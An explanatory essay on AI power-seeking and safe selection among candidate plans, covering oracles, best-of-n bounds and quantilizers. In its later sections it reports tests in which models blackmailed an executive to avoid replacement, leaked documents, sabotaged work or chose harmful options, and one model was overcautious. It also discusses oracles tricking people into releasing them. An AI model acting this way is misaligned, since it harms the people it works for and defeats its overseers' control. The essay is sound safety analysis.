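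Now suppose that pressing any of the five buttons except "down" on the first move kills the player. A rule that scores moves will then usually choose a fatal one. A rule that scores what is on the screen after 1,000 steps will usually choose "down", because far more screens are possible once the player has survived and left the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetability over actions seems less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice. People want systems they can direct toward results. The loop around a conditional predictor is retargetable over outcomes, since its score is a forecast of a result, but only within its candidate set. If the hospital group switches its goal from waiting times to costs, the loop may choose a different plan, but it can still choose only from the managers' three plans.

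Lack of skill can limit the outcomes a learning system can reach, much as a short list of candidate actions deliberately limits a capable predictor. The reinforcement learning algorithm DQN could not find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be sent to places throughout the level by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that training them on most reward functions will eventually produce systems that seek power.

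### From most goals to one goal

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to inferring real behavior from permuted goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, many more permutations of his values would make him prefer a crime. But the extra options don't make it more likely that he would have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from shuffling. He thinks the same holds for an AI with some ability to learn values and reasonably good training.

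Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They acknowledged in a footnote that some permuted goals may be likelier than others in practice, and noted in their discussion that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they argued that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking. Turner makes stronger claims in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). He predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and infers that an agent would "very probably" resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones.

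Thorstad is right about the logic. A result about "most permuted goals" shows that something will "very probably" happen only if the permuted goals are about equally likely. Permuted goals are also stranger than real ones. People who care about waiting times value a 40-minute wait about as much as a 41-minute wait, but a permuted goal can rank one best and the other worst.

His positive case for optimism doesn't fit the hospital's loop well, however. He argues that language models understand morality well enough not to pursue a crude goal at any cost. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumors for research. But he also finds it easy to see how rewards could go badly wrong if people had to write them down as simple formal targets, and the loop's forecast waiting time is that kind of target. A language model might refuse to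 propose the takeover, which would make it a better source of candidates. But once the takeover is on the list, the argmax has no way to reject it on moral grounds.

The direct argument from the hospital group's actual goal shows that the goal of short waiting times favors a takeover. The theorem doesn't show this, because the group didn't draw its goal at random either. The theorem suggests only that replacing waiting times with another target may not help much.

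### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection concerns how the count divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, the theorem implies that most permuted goals favor entering Dreamland.

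If an AI really would choose Dreamland because it contains more states, then safety is easy, because a large enough Dreamland would always draw the AI in. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see thousands of ways to count sheep as nearly the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents choose. That would also weaken the prediction that agents avoid shutdown, which relied on the same count.

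This is a serious objection to predicting behavior from a number that depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. A defender could reply that resources and freedom of action help with goals people actually have, while extra sheep don't. That seems correct, but it replaces a count over all permuted goals with a judgment about which goals are realistic. The informal argument always needed that judgment, and the theorem was supposed to make it unnecessary.

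### Having a use for power and seizing it

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for AI catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes far beyond avoiding shutdown. In the formal sense of power, even an agent that wants to save whales gains power when it gets better at saving them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't always wipe out their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in those rival states.

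Concern for others restrains an agent only if it affects the agent's choices, which in the loop means affecting either the score or the list of candidate actions. If the score counted the board's authority as well as waiting times, the takeover would be less attractive, by an amount that depends on the weights.

Turner and colleagues say they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others. Gaining power doesn't always take it from somebody else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that the group would accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. The board's veto is different because it lets the board stop the group's plans, so the group gains full control over those plans only if the board loses its veto.

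Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The theorems largely avoid this problem because they are about which action is best for a goal, but they cover only cases where "best" has an exact meaning.

### What holds without shuffled goals

Tarsney tried to find the part of the thesis that is true. He noted that earlier theorems, including those in a 2023 paper on trained agents by Krakovna and Kramar, rely on special assumptions about rewards or the agent's surroundings. He instead used general decision trees with a finite set of outcomes and assumed only that the agent maximizes expected utility.

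In his framework, a position's power depends on which lotteries over outcomes it lets an agent bring about. One of his results doesn't assume that goals are random. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the first position, because it can always move some probability toward an outcome it likes better. Having all-purpose resources such as money or computing power comes close to meeting this condition.

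Real choices rarely meet this condition, as Tarsney acknowledges, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. Removing the board's veto closes off every outcome in which the board still has a say. Someone who values those outcomes has a reason to keep the veto, so the result doesn't apply to the takeover plan.

For positions that involve such tradeoffs, he proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The other lets it choose one outcome to get with probability 1/2, and each of the rest then has probability 1/6. An agent that dreads one particular outcome takes the first option because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome takes the second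 because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power overall, since each gives more of a different kind.

Gallow's results are also mixed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he assumes randomly selected desires and finds that rational agents are biased toward choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged, and give them more choices later. In a discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he explained that extra later choices make a path more attractive because more plans run through it, but less attractive because it is harder to predict. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a given case. He also suggested that critics examine how he distributes probability over desires. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful.

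Tarsney's results are much more predictive if an agent has a real chance at *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better, and almost any agent would give something up or take some risk to get it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The general thesis has little predictive value in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and usually fails.

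He says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The case for worry also depends on alignment being difficult, which he regards as an open question. But he says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

The possibility of absolute power affects which plan a system picks from a list only if some plan on the list could deliver it. A search over every 1,000-word plan might find one, if such a plan exists and the predictor is good enough to recognize it. None of the managers' three plans could deliver absolute power.

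## Choosing among options that people wrote

No manager would think to write a plan that could deliver absolute power. This suggests a safety argument for any system that chooses from a list that people wrote:

1. Nobody on the panel would write a plan to seize control.
2. The system can return only a plan on the list.
3. The plan it returns does only what its authors understood it to do.

If all three statements are true, the system should not return a power-seeking plan.

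The argument doesn't depend on the goal or the predictor. It would hold even if every possible goal favored gaining power. If the forecasts were worthless or tampered with, the group would still end up with one of three plans that its own managers thought reasonable.

The hospital group's list appears to pass because its plans for a triage desk, telephone follow-ups and evening nurses don't mention the board or the office that measures waiting times. But each statement could be false of a similar list, even if no manager meant any harm.

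### Ordinary plans that happen to gain power

A manager can write a plan that gains power without trying to seize control. Suppose the manager who wants evening nurses finds an agency that charges less for a three-year contract with a large penalty for leaving early. She includes the contract in her plan to save money, and she understands the penalty clause. The board formally keeps its veto, but it can no longer afford to cancel the plan.

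The clause also changes the ranking. Each forecast in this table (the figures are invented) is an average over two cases, one in which the plan runs all year and one in which the board cancels it.

| Plan | Wait if it runs all year | Wait if canceled | Chance of cancellation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second triage desk | 42 minutes | 62 minutes | 25% | 47 minutes |
| Telephone follow-ups | 46 minutes | 62 minutes | 25% | 50 minutes |
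| Evening nurses, ordinary contract | 45 minutes | 62 minutes | 25% | 49 minutes |
| Evening nurses, penalty clause | 45 minutes | 62 minutes | 0% | 45 minutes |

The nurses would rank second with an ordinary contract, but the penalty clause moves them to first. The clause doesn't help treat any patients, and the triage desk gives shorter waits whenever the board leaves it alone. The forecasts are accurate, and the nurses rank first only because the clause keeps the board from cancelling their contract.

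A penalty clause gives up much less control than the takeover plan that a search of every 1,000-word plan might find. Gains in power on a list like this will usually be about as large as those people already write into contracts, which boards have long experience with. But a board that reads three proposals might see the clause as a reason against the plan, whereas the argmax treats it only as an advantage.

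The group can catch this case by running the predictor again to forecast each plan's waiting time, assuming the board cancels nothing. The triage desk then has the shorter wait, 42 minutes to 45. This reversal shows that the nurses' lead came from the clause. But the test only detects the kind of power that someone thought to check for.

The problem arises more often with longer lists. If one in 100 of the plans that managers write contains a clause like this, a list of three has about a 3% chance of including such a plan, and a list of 30 has about a 26% chance. If such clauses usually improve the forecast, those are also roughly the chances that the group adopts one.

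Some managers will also want power, and may offer good reasons for a plan that moves every ward's budget into their own office. To check that nobody on the panel would write such a plan, the group has to know the members and read what they wrote.

The choice can protect someone's power even when no listed plan would increase it. Suppose an official in the measuring office already leaves the longest waits out of the published average, and the telephone plan includes an audit of the records. The audit would expose the omission and raise the published average, so an accurate forecast makes the telephone plan look worse. The argmax then picks a plan that would not expose the official.

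A commenter on *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong's offer of prize money for good questions to ask a question-answering AI, described a more dramatic version, in which a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the offered courses of action would stop it. The question-answering AI will advise against that course, because a victorious hostile AI could give it the maximum reward. The advice would be disastrous even if every course on the list were innocent in itself.

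### Options that hand the choice back

Suppose one of the managers replaces her plan with "adopt whatever schedule the system recommends." The list still has three entries, and she understands the sentence she wrote, but she doesn't know which schedule the group will end up with. Her entry now covers an enormous candidate set. If the schedule gives each of 40 nurses one of three shifts, there are 3^40 possible schedules for a single day, or about 12 billion billion.

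The argmax tends to select options that delegate to a search using the same score, because they rank at least as high as every option the search covers. Suppose the system recommends the schedule with the best forecast, and the predictor accounts for this. The forecast for "adopt whatever schedule the system recommends" then equals the best forecast of any schedule in the search. If another manager wrote out a specific schedule as a rival option, the search would include it too, so its forecast couldn't be better.

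When an option has the system search for a plan, the danger depends on what the search can change. Assigning nurses to shifts resembles choosing among legal chess moves, since no assignment removes the governing board's veto. The search might still exploit how results are measured. If the office samples waiting times only on Tuesdays, the winning schedule will concentrate nurses on Tuesdays. "Adopt whatever plan the system recommends" is much more dangerous, because it again lets the system choose from every plan that fits in 1,000 words. "Let the system run the department's budget" is somewhere in between.

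A plan that looks specific can also delegate decisions. "Open a second triage desk" leaves whoever carries it out to decide where the desk goes, who staffs it and which service loses a room. If the managers decide, the result will probably resemble what they had in mind. But if a program picks each detail by its forecast effect on waiting times, it is choosing from a new candidate set that nobody wrote. The managers can rely on understanding their plans only if they also know who or what will decide the details.

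The people who submit options also need to have written them. If a manager asks a chatbot for ten ideas and submits one, the list includes an option written by a language model, though everyone else believes people wrote every option on it.

### Who searches, and who can judge the result

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, responded to Karnofsky's sketch of a program that goes through "all possible actions" and reports the best one. He pointed out that no useful planner works that way. To design Google Maps, he would start with a method such as A*, which estimates the remaining distance from each point to decide which routes to explore first. Faster versions of A* do not guarantee the best route. For hard problems, the answer therefore depends partly on the goal and partly on which plans the algorithm happens to generate easily.

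His example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer. People did this with original mathematics and new programs. A planner that finds better plans than people can would need similar abilities, so it would do much more than calculate and display results.

Yudkowsky counted four parts that Karnofsky's sketch left unexplained: the part that works out what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner that finds good actions without checking them all, and the function that explains the winning action to the user. When managers write the list, they replace the planner, and they need little explanation because they wrote the plans. The group still has to trust that its score expresses what it wants and that the predictor's model of the world is good.

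His other main objection was that people often can't judge the output. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will make a protein to cure cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

Requiring plans to be understandable creates other problems. If the system picks explanations by how accurate the resulting beliefs are, it may pick one that makes itself true. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, receives a hopeless prognosis, and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease. In a milder case, a hospital group might publish a forecast of nine-hour waits, causing patients to go elsewhere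 and the queues to shrink.

The reply is convincing about a tool that searches for plans and then reports them, but much less so about a list of three plans that people wrote. The managers can't check whether the evening nurses would really lead to 45 minutes, but they know what hiring the nurses involves. If the ranking is wrong, they end up with a worse plan that is still acceptable. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

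### Defenses of tools since 2012

The forum post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* accepts that nobody knows how to build a safe oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It rejects Gwern's economic argument that competition will push everyone toward agents anyway. The post argues that some unsafe design will always outperform the safe ones, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. It considers oracles a good place to stop because turning one into a free-roaming agent would take more work than removing the restraints from an existing agent, and because auditors could check a simple rule such as "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen."

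The post assumes that the technical problem of making oracles honest is already solved. In 2022 its author added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. One commenter doubted that companies would respect the line, because a company that has gained from each upgrade to its AI will insist that the system will still be narrow after the next one.

A rule about screens also doesn't control which plans appear on them. A rule about the set of candidate plans would address the danger more directly. The hospital group could adopt only plans filed by named people before the predictor ran, and an auditor could compare the adopted plan with the filed copies. The auditor would find it harder to tell whether a manager had pasted a chatbot's text into a plan.

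*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defends narrower tools that answer questions in a single domain, such as mathematics, but acknowledges that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate the user. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a doubt about oracles in general, citing an argument by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI gives little assurance because people still read its answers.

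### An untrusted system with a fixed list of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models a worst case in which an oracle receives a question and chooses one output. At least one possible output, called *e*, would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that can output anything will therefore choose *e*.

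A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a fixed list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, it answers one question with yes or no. Its goals might still favor escape, but it is hard to see how a single "yes" could persuade anyone to release it.

This design partly answers the question Yudkowsky left open. Picking one item from a list of N can transmit at most log₂ N bits, because log₂ N yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the item.

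| List | Items | Most that one choice can transmit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| The managers' plans | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Plans sampled from a language model | 16 | 4 bits |
| Plans of 1,000 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^4000 | about 13,300 bits |

A malicious predictor that ranked the managers' plans could affect the result by 1.6 bits, but every word of the adopted plan would still come from a manager. For 16 samples, the limit is 4 bits, which is the same limit as the maximum density ratio of 16, since log₂ 16 = 4. This limit covers only the choice among the samples and gives no assurance about their words, which come from the language model.

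A few additions to the display would break the limit. If the computer shows a forecast for each of the three plans, in whole minutes from 0 to 127, it can transmit 21 bits instead of 1.6. If it adds a 200-word explanation, it can transmit up to about 2,700 bits, using the same vocabulary. The explanation would help honest managers judge an honest ranking, but it would also give a dishonest system room to manipulate them. Karnofsky's tool displays likely consequences and runners-up, which leaves plenty of room for such manipulation.

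Armstrong and O'Rourke attach conditions to the design:

- **No dangerous answers on the list.** If people can't inspect every answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones.
- **Episodic reward.** The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are safe separately and dangerous together, a problem that also affects any system that makes many small choices.
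- **Questions whose best answer survives being read.** Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not the oracle says anything.

Their example of a risky question is which company's shares will do best next week. If investors believe the oracle and buy the shares it names, the price rises and the answer comes true. An oracle that people believe can therefore make an unlikely answer likely by giving it. In the hospital, whichever plan the system names as best might do well because it gets extra money and keener staff. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* lists this effect, known as performativity, among the basic difficulties with oracles.

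People may try to get around the limit by asking more questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that nobody trusts messages longer than 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but that the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. One oracle could supply the first half of the answer and another the second half. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message.

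The group also has to design the oracle's reward, because it never sees how the rejected plans would have worked out. For choosing research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. The hospital group could adopt the recommended plan at one site and a random plan from the list at another.

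Their second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give long answers. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from people and later checks it against events, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating readers. But the machine can check a forecast for a medical treatment only if someone tries the treatment. To get useful forecasts for its three plans, the group would have to commit to adopting one of them without seeing the forecasts whenever the machine hides the answer.

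A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced an earlier version of the work, asked whether the episodic condition simply assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory make it episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes if necessary. This reply leaves the question open, because training selects a system that earned high rewards, and that system may or may not care only about the current episode. In the discussion of *Contest*, another commenter made a similar complaint and asked for arguments about which systems training would produce.

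The short list loses less of its value if the condition fails, because a system with long-term aims could still choose only one of the three plans each time, each of which the managers would find acceptable on its own.

Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest* that this safety makes the oracle less useful. People can no longer ask whatever they like or talk at length to clarify what they meant. The oracle also can't suggest a plan that nobody put on the list, however good.

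### When no harmless option will work

A system that can choose only from a list must choose something on it, even if every option is bad. Suppose a budget cut rules out the triage desk and the nurses, and the phone company can't connect the new lines this year. The managers have a deadline to meet, so they submit two plans. One turns away patients after eight in the evening, and the other starts counting the wait only when a nurse first sees the patient. The system will choose whichever plan scores higher.

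The group could add an option to do nothing, but the system will choose it only if it has the best forecast, and people submit plans because they expect them to beat doing nothing. Someone needs the authority to reject the whole list, or the system needs a rule other than picking the highest score.

Language models have also faced situations in which no harmless option worked. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each played Alex, an AI that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a global outlook and that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shared that outlook. They also revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

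The experimenters then ruled out the ethical alternatives by implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

Across 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and GPT-4o 15%. Claude Opus 4 still did so 86% of the time when it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's aims. In a separate scenario with a conflict of goals but no threat of replacement, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a rival at least some of the time. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick was the only model to leak documents, which it did once.

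The models playing Alex could write any email, but the experimenters had limited which actions would work. In a demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's notes listed five options, including accepting replacement and writing to Kyle to suggest a conversation. The model rejected the first because its mission would fail and considered the second unlikely to succeed. These harmless options were available, but they scored badly against the goal. A "change nothing" entry on the hospital's list would have the same weakness.

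Anthropic cautioned against reading too much into the rates, because it had refined the prompts to get bad behavior out of its own models and had put the important facts unusually close together. It also reported that models generally preferred ethical means when those would work, and that it knew of no cases of the bad behavior in real use. But adding direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%, and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

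These language-model agents chose by their own reasoning, without an explicit score, so the hospital group can't use the rates to predict how its system, which picks the highest-scoring action, would behave.

Developers have since changed how their models behave in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely. In a longer account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI.

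Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve behavior on broader checks. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked better. A model can learn to get a perfect score on a particular test without becoming safer elsewhere.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, reports outside researchers' tests of 22 models in Anthropic's scenarios. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models used blackmail in at most 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the scenario as a test, and a commenter suggested that this awareness might explain some of the low rates. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found newer models sabotaging work and helping conceal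 fraud in other simulated settings.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a short written list, and it gave models two options in each workplace dilemma. Language models wrote the dilemmas, which covered 11 fields, including healthcare, and 25 people judged how harmful and realistic the dilemmas were. One option met the manager's goal but hurt people, for example by causing minor injuries to some workers, while the other hurt nobody but missed the goal. A control set replaced the human harm with damage to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

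A harmless option was always available. Qwen-3-8B chose it 7% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and Claude Sonnet 4 96%. But Claude Sonnet 4 was so cautious that it met its goal in only 13% of the furniture cases. When asked directly which option was more harmful, the models gave answers that matched people's, yet many still chose the harmful option.

An argmax that scored only the manager's goal would have chosen the harmful option in every dilemma, including those where only furniture was at risk, because that option always does better on the goal. If the hospital's list contains an option like that, the managers have to remove it before scoring.

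## Taking the best of a few samples

Managers can remove a harmful plan from a list they have read. But when the hospital group samples 16 plans from a language model and adopts the one with the best forecast, part of the appeal is that nobody has to read the other 15. The safety argument then has to be that the model hardly ever proposes a harmful plan, so the group is unlikely to adopt one from 16 samples.

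### The np bound

Let p be the probability that a single sample is harmful, where "harmful" covers whatever the group wants to avoid, such as a plan that removes the board's veto. The argument has four steps:

1. Best-of-n returns one of its n samples, so it can return a harmful plan only if at least one sample is harmful.
2. Each sample is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n.
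3. The chance that best-of-n returns a harmful plan is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^n.
4. That is never more than np, which the union bound gives even when the draws are not independent.

| Share of samples that are harmful | Best of 16 | Best of 1,024 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.10% | 63% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.7% | nearly 100% |
| One in 100 | 15% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

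These are worst cases, in which harmful plans outscore all the others. If harm is unrelated to the score, the chance of choosing a harmful plan stays at p however many samples the computer draws. If harmful plans always score lowest, the chance falls to p^n. The group should expect something close to the worst case for plans that remove the veto, because a plan that nobody can cancel gets a better forecast.

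The bound, like the limit on the density ratio, holds however the plans are scored. It depends only on n, which the group chooses, and p, whose value isn't known.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor built a decision rule called the quantilizer around a limit of this kind. She was a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky criticized, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Pac-Man example above used a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. Taylor's base distribution might instead be how likely a person would be to take each action.

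Each action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and every other action becomes impossible. Taylor's main guarantee, as summarized in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), is that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

The proof takes one line. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score ignores, and assume it is never negative. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so

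average of c under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × average of c under the base distribution.

Suppose the model's plans do £2,000 of unforecast harm on average. A quantilizer that picks from the top sixteenth then does at most £32,000 on average. These averages include rare disasters. A plan that comes up once in a million samples and does £1 billion of unforecast harm adds £1,000 to the first average and at most £16,000 to the second.

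The same proof works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. If harmful plans cost 1 and all others cost 0, the cost bound becomes the np bound. The two rules still distribute their choices differently:

| | Best of 16 | Quantilizer, top 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence without ties, in nats | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Average percentile of the chosen plan | 94.1 | 96.9 |
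| Chance of harm if 1% of plans are harmful and rank highest | 14.9% | 16% |
| Chance of harm if 1% are harmful and lie between the 90th and 91st percentiles | 3.6% | 0% |

MIRI reports that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this kind of cost limit, because a quantilizer already gives its best actions the maximum ratio and could raise the average score only by breaking the limit. Best-of-16 puts some probability on middling plans. A quantilizer that picks from the top 11.8% would match best-of-16's average percentile with a largest density ratio of only 8.5.

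The group could approximate a quantilizer by having the computer score 1,600 sampled plans and pick one of the top 100 at random. No plan would become more than 16 times likelier, even though the computer would score 100 times as many plans as in best-of-16. The pick must be random, because if a manager chose her favorite of the 100, the limit would rise to 1,600 times.

Taylor's rule also addresses the old objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since doing so is usually good enough. According to MIRI, a quantilizer avoids this problem if handing the decision to a maximizer would be bizarre under its base distribution. But people sometimes do hand over decisions this way, as when managers write "adopt whatever schedule the system recommends". If one in 20 sampled plans delegates to a search, best-of-16 will adopt such a plan up to 56% of the time.

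### Hidden harms and three games

The cost bound assumes that harm is never negative, so the score can overstate how good a plan is but never understate it. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. It splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out, and assumes that the implicit reward averages no worse than −k across human demonstrations. The post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention a possible failure when writing down the reward, but should not often cause that failure when demonstrating the task.

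If the implicit reward can't exceed some number c, Carey's version of Taylor's theorem guarantees a quantilizer at least its average explicit reward, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q. Suppose the true wait is 1 minute shorter than forecast for nine plans in ten, and 9 minutes longer than forecast for the rest. These hidden effects average zero, so k is 0. But the harmful plans could be exactly the top 10% by score, and a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would then cause a wait 9 minutes longer than forecast every time. This matches the formula's last term, which is 9 minutes when c is 1 minute and q is 0.1.

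If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing loses its guarantee, and only copying the demonstrations still has one. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizers therefore suit cases where the score is too optimistic. A forecast of *published* waiting times is probably too optimistic, since people have more reason to make a published figure look better than worse.

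Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with a misleading explicit reward in two of them and an incomplete one in the third:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the explicit reward was how far right it was. An agent trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward, but the explicit reward was its forward lean. The trained agent leaned forward and fell over.
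- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game score. The designer also wanted the agent not to trap the ball between two bumpers, which scores points indefinitely, and the trained agent trapped it.

To build the quantilizers, Carey took recordings of people playing, kept those with the highest explicit reward, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared this method with imitating all the recordings and with reinforcement learning on the explicit reward.

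The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks. In Hopper, the one that used the top 1% of recordings also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those that used larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task in which the theorem's conditions held. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates his results.

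Small samples may explain some of this. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top 1% is about four games. He also noted that the network only approximates the quantilizer, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it needs only a model to sample from and a score, with no further training.

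### A KL limit permits much more

Developers more often limit selection by its KL divergence from the base distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models as the product of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Best-of-16 diverges from the base distribution by 1.84 nats, but another method that stays within 1.84 nats can be less safe by a factor of about 10,000.

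Suppose the model proposes a certain takeover plan once in a million samples. A policy could adopt that plan with probability x and otherwise sample from the model as usual. Its KL divergence is

x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million, this comes to 1.84 nats when x is about 16.5%. Best-of-16 can reach only 0.0016%. The average logarithm of the density ratio can stay small even when the ratio on a single plan is huge, because the logarithm of 165,000 is only 12 and the policy chooses that plan only 16.5% of the time.

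Making the plan rarer barely helps. The table compares three limits, including one on *total variation*, which here means the share of probability that selection may move from some plans to others.

| Limit on selection | Plan proposed once in a million | Plan proposed once in a trillion | Plan never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 16 | 0.0016% | 0.0000000016% | 0% |
| KL divergence at most 1.84 nats | 16.5% | 7.6% | 0% |
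| Total variation at most 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation because it at least keeps impossible actions impossible. They prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the score become more likely, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Holding the one-in-a-million plan to a probability of 0.0016% through KL divergence alone would require a limit of about 0.00003 nats, which would rule out almost any useful selection.

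A system that trades score against KL divergence would use its KL budget this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. That policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the products to add up to 1. How far a plan's score leads the others therefore matters, whereas best-of-n uses only the plan's rank.

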